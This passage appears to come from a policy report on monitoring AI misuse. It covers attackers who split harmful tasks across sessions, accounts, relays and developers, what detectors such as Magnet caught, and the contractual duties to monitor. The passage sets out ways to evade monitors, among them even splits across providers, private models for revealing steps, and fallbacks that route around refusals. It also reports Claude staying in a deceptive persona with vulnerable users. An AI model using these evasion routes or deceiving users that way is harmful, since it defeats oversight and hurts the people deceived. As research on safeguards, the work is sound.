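In a real attack of this kind, Anthropic would receive ordinary programming requests and would have no record of refusals that it could investigate. Even a perfect classifier would find nothing harmful in Claude's answers.

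### Judging users instead of prompts

A year later, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argued in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that a detector has to keep state, meaning it records a user's earlier requests and consults them when judging a new one. They built a test from 50 harmful biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model asked GPT-5 a series of innocent-looking questions and combined the answers, the two models together got about half right.

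The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that judged one prompt at a time, scored 0.60 on the innocent-looking questions. Training it on examples of exactly this attack raised its score to 0.76.

They then tried judging users by their histories of 10 to 400 prompts. Their software selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each history and gave them to a larger model, Llama 3 70B, which decided whether the user was harmful. This raised the larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a longer record seems to help most when the model reading it can reason well.

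The choice of prompts to keep also mattered. A simpler version kept the most recent ones, so an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the incriminating ones out. Padding with harmless requests still caused many more false alarms in the better version.

Brown and colleagues assumed that the company could trace all of a user's requests to one identifier. They acknowledged that an attacker could switch between accounts, but pointed out that this takes effort, may require new payment details and can look suspicious. That argument is weaker when the attacker uses several developers, because they need only one ordinary account with each, as many honest customers have.

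### Magnet's attack experiment

Isak and Dressman measured how much an attacker gains by dividing a task. They chose two goals, a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures the victim to it) and a simple incendiary weapon. They gave the expert's steps for each goal to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in three ways, and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

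| How the model received the steps | Average success |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One at a time in the same conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate session with a new agent | 37.4% |

The new agents received only the earlier results they needed, with no conversation history. Success was therefore twice as high in separate sessions as with a single prompt. The 95% confidence intervals for the three averages don't overlap. Refusals also made up a smaller share of failed attempts in separate sessions, which fits the idea that a model refuses more readily when it can tell what the whole task is for.

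GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no meaningful rise. Twenty runs per combination are too few to rank the models, and two goals can't represent all misuse. A run counted as a success if another model judged that the result met at least half the items on a checklist, so some successful runs would have left the attacker with work to do.

### Adding up what each user has obtained

Magnet, the detector from the same work, starts with a list of attacks written by experts, who break each attack into the components it requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. It ignores the user's stated reasons, because an attacker can invent those.

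The marks for one session form a row of zeros and ones. Magnet combines a user's rows, marking a component if any session produced it. Suppose an expert has listed an attack with three components, and the employee's scan, question and script each supply one. The rows are 100, 010 and 001, and together they make 111. Repeated requests add no new marks, and harmless sessions don't erase earlier ones. Magnet flags the user once the combined row covers a chosen fraction of any listed attack's components.

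Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test cases. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of attacks found, and F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges a user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
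| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's method added only three points of recall over the detector that kept 20 messages. Its advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out the rest of the attack.

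Magnet could also suit companies that promise not to store text, because the detector needs only the marks once a model has marked a session. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under some of its zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. The marks are more useful against decomposed misuse than a running risk score, because they record what kind of help the user received even when each answer looked harmless. But Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already described.

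The results also depend on one observer having all of an attacker's sessions. Isak and Dressman linked sessions by a single user ID and excluded attackers who spread their work over several accounts. Each attack stayed within one model family. They expect that attackers would succeed more often if they sent each step to the model least likely to detect the danger, but they didn't test this. If the employee gets the scan from Claude and the script from GPT, Anthropic and OpenAI could each run Magnet and each would have only one mark.

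An account that combines too many people causes the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose an attack has six components, and in any month one in 1,000 honest users of the coding assistant needs any given component for legitimate work. If 5,000 users share one key, the chance that at least one of them obtains a given component is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the components are independent, the chance that the account collects all six is about 96%. A developer running Magnet on that key would almost certainly flag the operator for an attack nobody was attempting. The developer needs safety identifiers to keep the users' rows separate.

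### Whether the alarm comes at the right time

A detector may correctly identify a harmful task too late to stop it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested when monitors flag misuse. The benchmark has about 6,200 agent traces, including 582 harmful tasks divided into steps and 583 harmless counterparts. The monitors read each trace as it unfolded and were allowed to falsely flag at most 10% of the harmless ones.

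Most monitors detected between 78% and 96% of the harmful divided tasks. The researchers also counted only first alarms that came between the agent's first harmful commitment and when it completed the goal. By that measure, the monitors succeeded on only 14% to 50% of the tasks, mostly because they raised the alarm too early.

An early alarm is better than a late one for preventing harm, but it is harder to act on because the evidence may not exist yet. When Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms, many came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came when the trace contained nothing harmful. A human reviewer might reasonably dismiss such an alarm, and an automatic block would also stop people whose next step was innocent. Some alarms were only slightly early. Counting alarms up to four messages before the first harmful commitment as successes raised the success rates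 of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much conversation history helps. With the same limit on false alarms, a monitor that read only the agent's current message found 78% of the harmful divided tasks, and one that read the whole conversation so far found 96%. Most of the tasks contained at least one message that looked suspicious on its own, which is encouraging for a developer that receives only part of a task.

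However, the 10% limit on false alarms is lenient. If one task in 10,000 is harmful, a million tasks include 100 harmful ones. A monitor with 96% recall would find 96 of them and falsely flag about 100,000 harmless tasks, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. A company with that much traffic would have to set a stricter limit and miss more harmful tasks.

Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the orchestrator in tasks that use subagents, but they didn't test how much recall falls when parts of a trace are missing. A single model wrote nearly everything in their traces after the original requests, including the tool results, so real attacks may be harder to recognise.

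### Linking requests from different accounts

A company could look for related requests even when different accounts send them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups requests with related content and passes suspicious groups to a model, which judges whether each one is a coordinated attack. It caught more misuse, and caught it earlier, than a monitor that judged each conversation separately. It worked much better when background traffic was 10 times the volume of the attack than when it was 100 times, and the researchers concluded that it "does not solve" the problem.

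Requests that serve the same goal may use quite different words. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small search model to find earlier requests that served the same goal as a new one. A second model then judged the new request alongside the earlier ones. For one of the judging models they tried, recall rose from 52% with one earlier request to 74% with five.

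Among 50,000 real user queries, the search's top result belonged to the right task about 96% of the time. That fell to 77% after the researchers added similar requests from other tasks. The method also needs the text of old requests, which is not kept for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Liao and colleagues list identities split across providers and accounts as a gap in the method's coverage.

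Better search can't close that gap completely. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* by comparing two cases. Suppose three apparently unconnected accounts each ask for one component of an attack. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers with legitimate reasons for asking. The company's records can be identical in both cases, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart. The company must either refuse some honest people or let some attacks through.

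Researchers tested detectors on 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same kinds of help. Each detector was allowed to refuse at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best practical detector within both limits still let through 97.6% of the attacks. A detector given perfect information about what each request provided could stop every attack, but only by refusing about 22% of the innocent requests.

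Attacks were easier to stop when accounts were recognisable. With perfect knowledge of the requests and an attacker who made only one attempt, a rule against unfamiliar accounts could stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of innocent requests, provided honest users kept returning under familiar accounts. If honest users also appeared under new accounts each time, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of innocent requests. Recognisable accounts helped less when attackers could try again after a refusal.

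The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard by choosing innocent requests that matched the attackers' as closely as possible. But the company in their model has all the requests, which gives it one advantage over a developer that receives only part of a divided task.

### Six components and several developers

None of these experiments measures what happens when several developers each hold part of the record. For a rough estimate, suppose an attack needs six components and the attacker requests each one from a developer chosen at random. Each developer runs a detector like Magnet on its own records and flags the attacker once that developer has supplied four components.

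With one developer, a flag is certain. With two, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways to divide the components. Both developers receive fewer than four only if each receives exactly three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways. The chance of a flag is therefore 44/64, or 69%.

There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to distribute six components among three developers. A given developer receives exactly four components in 60 of them, five in 12 and all six in one, for a total of 73. Two developers can't both receive four or more, so if the components are distributed at random, the chance that some developer flags the attacker is 3 × 73/729 = 219/729, or about 30%. If the attacker deliberately gives each developer two components, the chance is zero.

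Developers could respond by flagging customers sooner, but honest customers need some of the same components. Suppose each honest customer uses one developer and has an independent 10% chance of needing any given component for legitimate work. The results are:

| Components that trigger a flag | Two developers, random split | Three developers, random split | Three developers, even split | Honest customers flagged per 100,000 |
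|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 30% | 0% | 127 |
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 0% | 1,585 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11,427 |

Lowering the threshold from four to three raises the chance of catching a random split among three developers from 30% to 88%, but it produces about 12 times as many false alarms and still doesn't catch an even split. A threshold of two catches every attacker in the table, but it also flags more than a tenth of honest customers.

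The calculation's most important omission is that one component may be incriminating by itself. If each of the six components has an independent 10% chance of looking harmful to the developer that receives it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, however the attacker divides them among developers. Combining this with the four-component rule would raise the chance of detecting a random split among three developers from 30% to about 63%. The 47% figure is plausible, since the detector that judged sessions separately in the Magnet study found 45% of attacks.

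An attacker can reduce that chance by running the most revealing components on a private model, much as Jones and colleagues did with the harmful part of their tasks. This also leaves the developers fewer components to count. If the attacker keeps two of the six and splits the other four at random between two developers, a developer reaches four only by receiving all of them. The chance that one does is 2/16, or 12.5%, compared with 69% when all six go to the developers.

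The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that a developer recognises every component it supplies, since Magnet missed a quarter of attacks even with the user's whole record. The calculation is also too pessimistic in treating the components as separate and equally valuable, since a single request can reveal most of a task, as the last planning call does in the 40-call example.

It also counts only developers. A router or operator that handled all six components and ran the same detector would be certain to raise a flag, as the single developer would.

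## Relays, stolen keys and operations that used several developers' models

Some attackers have divided their work among several developers' models, and some of them got caught. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of these operations, Anthropic received only part of the work.

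### A dating-app network that used three kinds of model

A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised conversations with real people, but Claude operated most of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

The studio gave each developer's model a separate job. Claude held the conversations, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. A small model from another developer rated the attractiveness of faces, checked photos and voice recordings, and suggested replies for gig workers. The gig workers had their own profiles on the apps, about one for every three of Claude's. They took video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps seem genuine.

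The developer of the small model would have received requests for short replies, and the developer of the image model would have received requests for portraits, neither of which is unusual. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic concluded that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still answered as the persona.

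Keeping more of the conversations wouldn't necessarily have solved this, because the fact that made them fraudulent was in the studio's advertising, which described its service as fully human.

The studio also used Claude to build the apps, which gave Anthropic another source of information. Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention, but it describes the developers' internal documentation, which someone reading only the chats would not have had. Anthropic probably got its overview from the programming work, much as it could from the last planning call in the 40-call example. The accounts were also suspicious because most belonged to relay networks in China. Anthropic often stops such accounts through general checks for account abuse, whatever they are used for.

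Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and those of its employees. It told the other developers how the studio had used their models, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. Nobody has published what those developers found in their records, so we don't know whether either developer had already noticed something wrong.

### Clues about work done elsewhere

A developer can learn from its own records that another developer's model is involved. A person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write at least 1,500 fake headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. Claude doesn't generate images, so Anthropic inferred that other companies' models had probably made the images.

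Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, was collecting answers from the best model of an American competitor of Anthropic to improve its own model, and it had Claude grade them. The grading gave Anthropic clearer evidence of an operation aimed mainly at another company.

In a case in Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic searched its own records. It found an account used to generate political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. The same person used the same method to advertise shops, so a reviewer who saw only some of the requests might have mistaken the account for a marketing business's.

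Anthropic describes nine influence operations. It began investigating two of them after outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. It found the other seven through its own detection systems or investigations.

### Decomposed misuse that stayed with one developer

Several cases resemble the decomposed attacks that researchers had tried in the laboratory. An Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts in 16 organisations to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but Anthropic reports that its safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions.

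A group in northern Yemen divided its work on guided weapons in a similar way, so that no single session revealed the purpose. It ran several instances of Claude at once and had one write code, one do research and one review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why.

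In a third case, the manager of a purchasing operation in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers for goods with military uses. Anthropic notes that the individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, seemed mundane. But he also had Claude write briefings to his director that openly described avoiding European trade controls.

Anthropic found all three operations, which is better than we would expect from a monitor that judges each request separately. But it had most of the relevant conversations in its own records, so we can't tell from these cases how well it would do if a competitor held half of those conversations.

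### Attacks that ran on other people's keys

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. In one breach, the attacker stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The attacker, apparently working alone, then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

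Anthropic received the attacker's requests under the accounts of innocent customers, mixed with those customers' normal work. The attacker also switched between keys. A detector that judges each account separately would have attributed a small part of the campaign to each of several unrelated customers. Closing those accounts would have cut off the victims as well as the attacker.

Anthropic still attributed the whole campaign to one person. It doesn't explain how, but the detail in its account suggests that it could read much of the text. It may have seen the same targets and home-made tools under different keys. The attacker also compared findings from different AI models, so other developers may have records of the campaign that Anthropic never received.

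Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and neither the key's owner nor Anthropic stopped its use during that time. A customer might choose to keep its records for less than three weeks.

Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had previously attacked hotel booking and finance companies, stole several developers' keys at once by tricking an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing them. The attacker then used the keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets. In about four days, the attacker tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies. Anthropic reports that the aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model and that every attempt failed.

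As with keys stolen from a gateway, each developer would have attributed the thief's requests to the vendor, and only the vendor could link all the stolen keys to one theft.

### Theft that shows up on the bill

Other thieves steal access to sell it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several such thefts for Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). "LLMjacking" means using someone else's account to run large language models. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the study's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves.

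Defenders can notice use on this scale without reading any prompts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. Business Standard (2026) describes a faster theft, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never switched on the cloud's AI services, so any use was a warning sign.

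Google's investigators found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run gateways that pool stolen access and resell it. Sugue reports that one gateway charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs.

Researchers can also watch this trade without access to the victims' accounts. Pillar Security set up honeypots (decoy servers that look like unprotected AI services) and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a supply chain behind these attacks for finding exposed services, testing them and selling access.

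Unusual spending reveals the theft but not what the buyers did with the model. The victim doesn't know who the buyers are, and the thief who runs the gateway has no reason to help. The hacktivist's campaign also shows that a thief who keeps the keys for private use and hides among the owner's normal requests may not cause a spike in spending.

### The relay market

Relays sell this kind of access as a regular service. Because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, many customers there buy from a relay.

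*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the market into four layers. Merchants sell payment cards and ready-made accounts. Pool managers combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and switch to another when a developer flags one. Relays sell access to the pools and provide billing and customer support. The customers are mostly programmers and small companies, with some larger buyers. One business often runs both the pool and the relay.

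One seller offered $3,333 worth of Claude use for 425 yuan, or about $60, and the cheapest relay that Lenhard tracked charged 97.8% less than the official price. Discounts that large are hard to explain without fraud, free trials or stolen access, though a buyer may not know how the relay gets its accounts.

The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that resellers advertise on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao and accept payment through WeChat and Alipay. Some of the money moves in cryptocurrency, which Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) traces. Payment records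 could identify a relay's owners or customers even if AI companies can't.

China's government has also acknowledged the market. In June, its Ministry of State Security warned programmers that relays might leak or sell their data, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). The ministry has no obvious reason to support American companies' complaints, so its warning is independent evidence that relays are common.

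#### How many relays there are

The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and its total later grew to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026), published the same day, used the earlier count. The two figures come from different stages of the same search. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from new relays and how much from more thorough searching.

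The total may still be too low. About 99% of the first 10,867 servers ran one of two related programs, while Lenhard found that nearly all the relays he examined ran one of two other programs, so the two researchers may have studied different parts of the market. One business can run many servers, though, so the 80,000 servers may belong to fewer sellers.

Team Cymru also found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to one group of 304 relays over eight days in late August. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much as they downloaded. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated use, but the researchers couldn't read any prompts. The ratio is weak evidence of misuse, because an ordinary coding agent also sends far more text than it receives when it resends the conversation with every call. Team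 Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can look up the traffic from those addresses.

#### What a relay does to correlation

A relay makes it harder to tell which requests come from the same person. Suppose the employee buys access from a relay that sends each request through one of its 100 accounts, chosen at random. The chance that Monday's scan, Wednesday's question and Friday's script all go through different accounts is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. Each account also carries requests from many strangers, and linking those requests by mistake can cause the same false alarms as an operator's shared key.

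MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, makes the same point about relays that mix traffic from different accounts and clouds. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and describe the mixing as deliberate. According to their joint advisory (September 2026), Chinese companies spread their work over several developers, clouds and routers "to avoid single-point detection", and switch automatically when one route stops working. The agencies may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them.

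### Moonshot's customers and Claude's answers

The agencies were writing about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and legitimate, but American developers forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Anthropic's investigation of distillation led it to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi.

Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a relay network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

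Moonshot knew who its customers were. Anthropic had the text of the forwarded requests but could link them only to fraudulent accounts. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded data about one person's movements from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could ban the accounts used to forward the request, but only Moonshot could have suspended the customer.

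Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did the same with some of its customers. A criminal group did the reverse. It sold buyers cheap "Claude" access that sent their requests to another model, and it stole their Anthropic passwords. In all these cases, customers were wrong about which company received their requests.

Spreading requests over many accounts also makes each account look ordinary. The averages for four Chinese companies, calculated from Anthropic's figures, differ widely:

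| Company | Requests to Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Zhipu | About 771,000 in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | More than 3,500 | About 850 |

Many programmers send more than six requests a day, so a limit on requests per account would not have exposed Moonshot's forwarding. Anthropic instead looks for irregular details that accounts share and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. It can also require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

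When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so tracing an account to one company doesn't establish who sent a particular request through it.

### Relays, zero data retention and fallback in biology

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, although similar work can also help develop vaccines. Anthropic's staff investigated because the application named a military research institute.

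Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic says three features limited what it could see. The platform hid its users' location, it reached Claude through a zero data retention (ZDR) service, and its developers built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. The fallback meant that Anthropic might not receive the requests most likely to concern it, and that the competitor would receive them without knowing that Claude was likely to refuse.

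The platform's developers exposed it to Anthropic by using Claude to work on it, through relays and fake accounts outside the ZDR service. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of the fallback. As with the dating apps, Anthropic seems to have learned how the whole system worked from the people building it, which it could not have done if they had written the code with another company's model.

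Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays, and informed the affected developers and government authorities. The platform was back within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

In another case, a relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifier didn't block it, because the proposal was to weaken the virus and the research had legitimate uses. The account's logins provided evidence that the text did not, because Anthropic traced them to addresses also used by a group of accounts it had already banned.

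These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not allege that any of them intended harm. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Relay use alone is therefore not enough to identify a dangerous project.

### What the published cases leave out

These investigations show that a developer with a partial view can still find misuse. Anthropic uncovered deception that wasn't visible in any one exchange, attacks made under innocent customers' names, and a competitor's customers behind thousands of fraudulent accounts. It usually had evidence other than the harmful request itself, such as programming help, suspicious accounts or a tip.

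But nobody can calculate a detection rate from a list of successful detections. If Anthropic describes 30 operations, it might have caught 30 out of 35 or 30 out of 3,000. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical.

Anthropic's report probably overrepresents careless attackers. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic's systems, then repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated. Someone who never explained the plan to Claude and built the surrounding software elsewhere would be less likely to appear in the report.

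Developers can't see some operations at all. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects a Chinese-linked espionage group of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems the group had already broken into. Only the victim, its cloud provider or someone investigating the break-in could find the activity. Similarly, Anthropic's report can't measure misuse of Claude on Bedrock, where AWS holds the text.

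Anthropic found only one case involving a model in the same class as Fable and Mythos, an attempt at distillation, and it credits strong safeguards for the low number. That number is hard to interpret, however, because Fable only went on sale in June and the report covers less than three months of its use.

Operations can also run for some time before they are caught. The hacktivist was active for a month before being caught, and the dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in the two weeks that Anthropic examined. Anthropic also counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July.

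Developers could estimate how many operations they miss by comparing lists of the ones they have found. Suppose OpenAI independently identified 20 operations that had also used Claude, and Anthropic had already found 12 of them. That would suggest Anthropic finds about 60% of such operations. The true share would probably be lower, because both companies are likely to find the most obvious ones. Neither company has published such a comparison. The Kenyan case, which Anthropic learned about from OpenAI, is only one example.

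Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions. In June, it made 30 days' data retention a condition of using Fable, which lost it some customers' goodwill. Three months later, it published cases in which zero data retention had helped people avoid detection. In the biology section, it calls data retention one of the "necessary ingredients" of safe access. It also competes with the Chinese developers it accuses.

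There are reasons to believe Anthropic's account anyway. Team Cymru, Google and China's own security ministry confirm that relays or stolen access are widespread, though they don't confirm the details of individual cases. Anthropic also published facts that reflect badly on it. For example, Claude went along with surveillance work for a Chinese state security office across many sessions, and the biology platform returned within days of a ban.

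The cases only partly support the argument for retention. Linking a month of attacks under several stolen keys would be very difficult without stored text. But an unexpected bill, a shared login address and a classifier's block all provided useful evidence without anyone having to keep every prompt.

The cases also don't settle who should keep the text. Customer-held monitoring might have helped the companies whose keys the hacktivist stole, since they wanted to stop the thief. It would do little against a relay, which would receive the alerts about its own traffic. Screening customers may not keep such businesses out either, since the biology platform reached Claude through companies that already had ZDR agreements.

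## Who is obliged to monitor

Anthropic found the dating-app network and the hacktivist through voluntary monitoring. A duty to monitor would come from a contract or a law, and the source determines who can enforce it. Usually only the other party to a contract can enforce it, and that party may choose not to. A regulator can enforce a law to protect people who aren't party to any contract, such as the firm whose servers the employee wants to break into.

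### What the contracts require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends Claude a request, including customers of clouds and authorised resellers and the end users of other companies' products. The employee therefore has to follow it on every route. It forbids exploiting weaknesses in a system without the owner's permission, and spreading malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic says in the policy that its Safeguards team monitors use, but doesn't commit to continuing to do so. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may" warn the customer, slow the customer's requests or end its access.

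The coding assistant's operator also accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which make it responsible for all activity under its account. It must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised the account, and must answer reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses Claude. If a victim sues Anthropic because the operator's users broke the rules, the operator has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The usual limit on damages, one year's fees, doesn't apply to such claims. The terms don't require the operator to read its users' requests, but this liability gives it a reason to. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also makes customers responsible for everyone who reaches OpenAI's models through their applications.

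Anthropic also holds users responsible for the agents they build, including what those agents do through tools and connected systems. Read literally, this covers an agent that plans an attack with Claude and carries it out with another company's model, even though Anthropic would have no record of what the other model was used for.

On Bedrock, the operator must follow both AWS's contract and Anthropic's, because AWS lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude under Anthropic's own terms. Anthropic's terms require customers to notify it of a compromised account, even though it can't see the account's requests. Such a notice may be one of the few ways Anthropic learns of a theft on Bedrock.

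The other contract is the Customer Agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated in June. It treats anything a customer permits or helps someone else to do as the customer's own act. A customer that becomes aware of a violation by an end user must suspend that user immediately. This duty could discourage monitoring, since a customer that never examines its users' requests will rarely become aware of violations. A separate policy from AWS (2025) forbids customers to "facilitate or allow" certain uses of its AI services, such as unlawful tracking, but doesn't specify how to detect them.

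AWS itself takes on little obligation to monitor. It "may" use automated detection on Bedrock and may suspend a customer whose use endangers a third party, but it doesn't promise to do either.

Microsoft asks much more of its customers. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI services requires them to detect fraudulent behaviour when users open accounts and afterwards, put strong controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, and report suspected abuse immediately. A customer that builds an autonomous system must make sure that people can monitor the system's actions, notice anomalies and step in. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), since June the code has covered every model that customers deploy through Foundry, including other developers' models.

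This comes closest to a contractual duty to monitor, and it falls on the operator. But the code doesn't specify how long to keep records or whether to review requests together. An operator could check each of the employee's three requests separately, find nothing, and still comply. Microsoft also analyses prompts for patterns of abuse, but customers with a dedicated account team can apply to have that monitoring modified. For those customers, detection depends more on their own checks.

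Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), OpenRouter has no obligation to control what customers send. It may screen or block any request without notice, and may suspend a customer if a developer asks it to, which gives developers a way to stop an individual customer whose identity they don't know. OpenRouter also warns that its own and the developers' monitoring systems will flag unauthorised attempts to break models' safeguards, so it evidently does some monitoring that it hasn't promised to do.

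OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) likewise makes the customer solely responsible for any breach of a developer's rules. OpenRouter's standard terms usually limit what a customer can recover by suing it to the amount the customer paid in the past year or $100, whichever is higher. Failing to detect an attacker would therefore cost OpenRouter little under its contracts.

OpenRouter's standard customers must require their own users to follow the developers' rules. The coding assistant's operator would include this requirement in its terms with the small firm, and the firm would pass it on to the employee. Each contract requires the next party to follow the rules, but most let that party decide whether to check compliance.

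| Party | Required by contract | Allowed by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No promise to customers that it will monitor | Monitor, question and suspend customers |
| AWS | No promise to customers that it will monitor | Run automated checks, question and suspend customers |
| OpenRouter | No promise to customers that it will monitor | Screen requests, suspend customers |
| Operator on Bedrock | Suspend a user once it knows of a violation; answer Anthropic's reasonable questions | Monitor its own users |
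| Operator on Foundry | Detect fraudulent users, control inputs and outputs, keep autonomous systems under human oversight | Choose its own methods |
| Operator on OpenRouter | Make its users follow the developers' rules; supply information on request | Monitor its own users |

These are contracts with customers and don't show what the companies have promised one another. Anthropic writes that its rules for Fable and Mythos "follow the model" onto every cloud, and that its usage policy, live classifiers and enforcement apply even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). AWS may therefore have a duty to Anthropic to check Fable's traffic, which only Anthropic could enforce.

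### The EU's rules for developers

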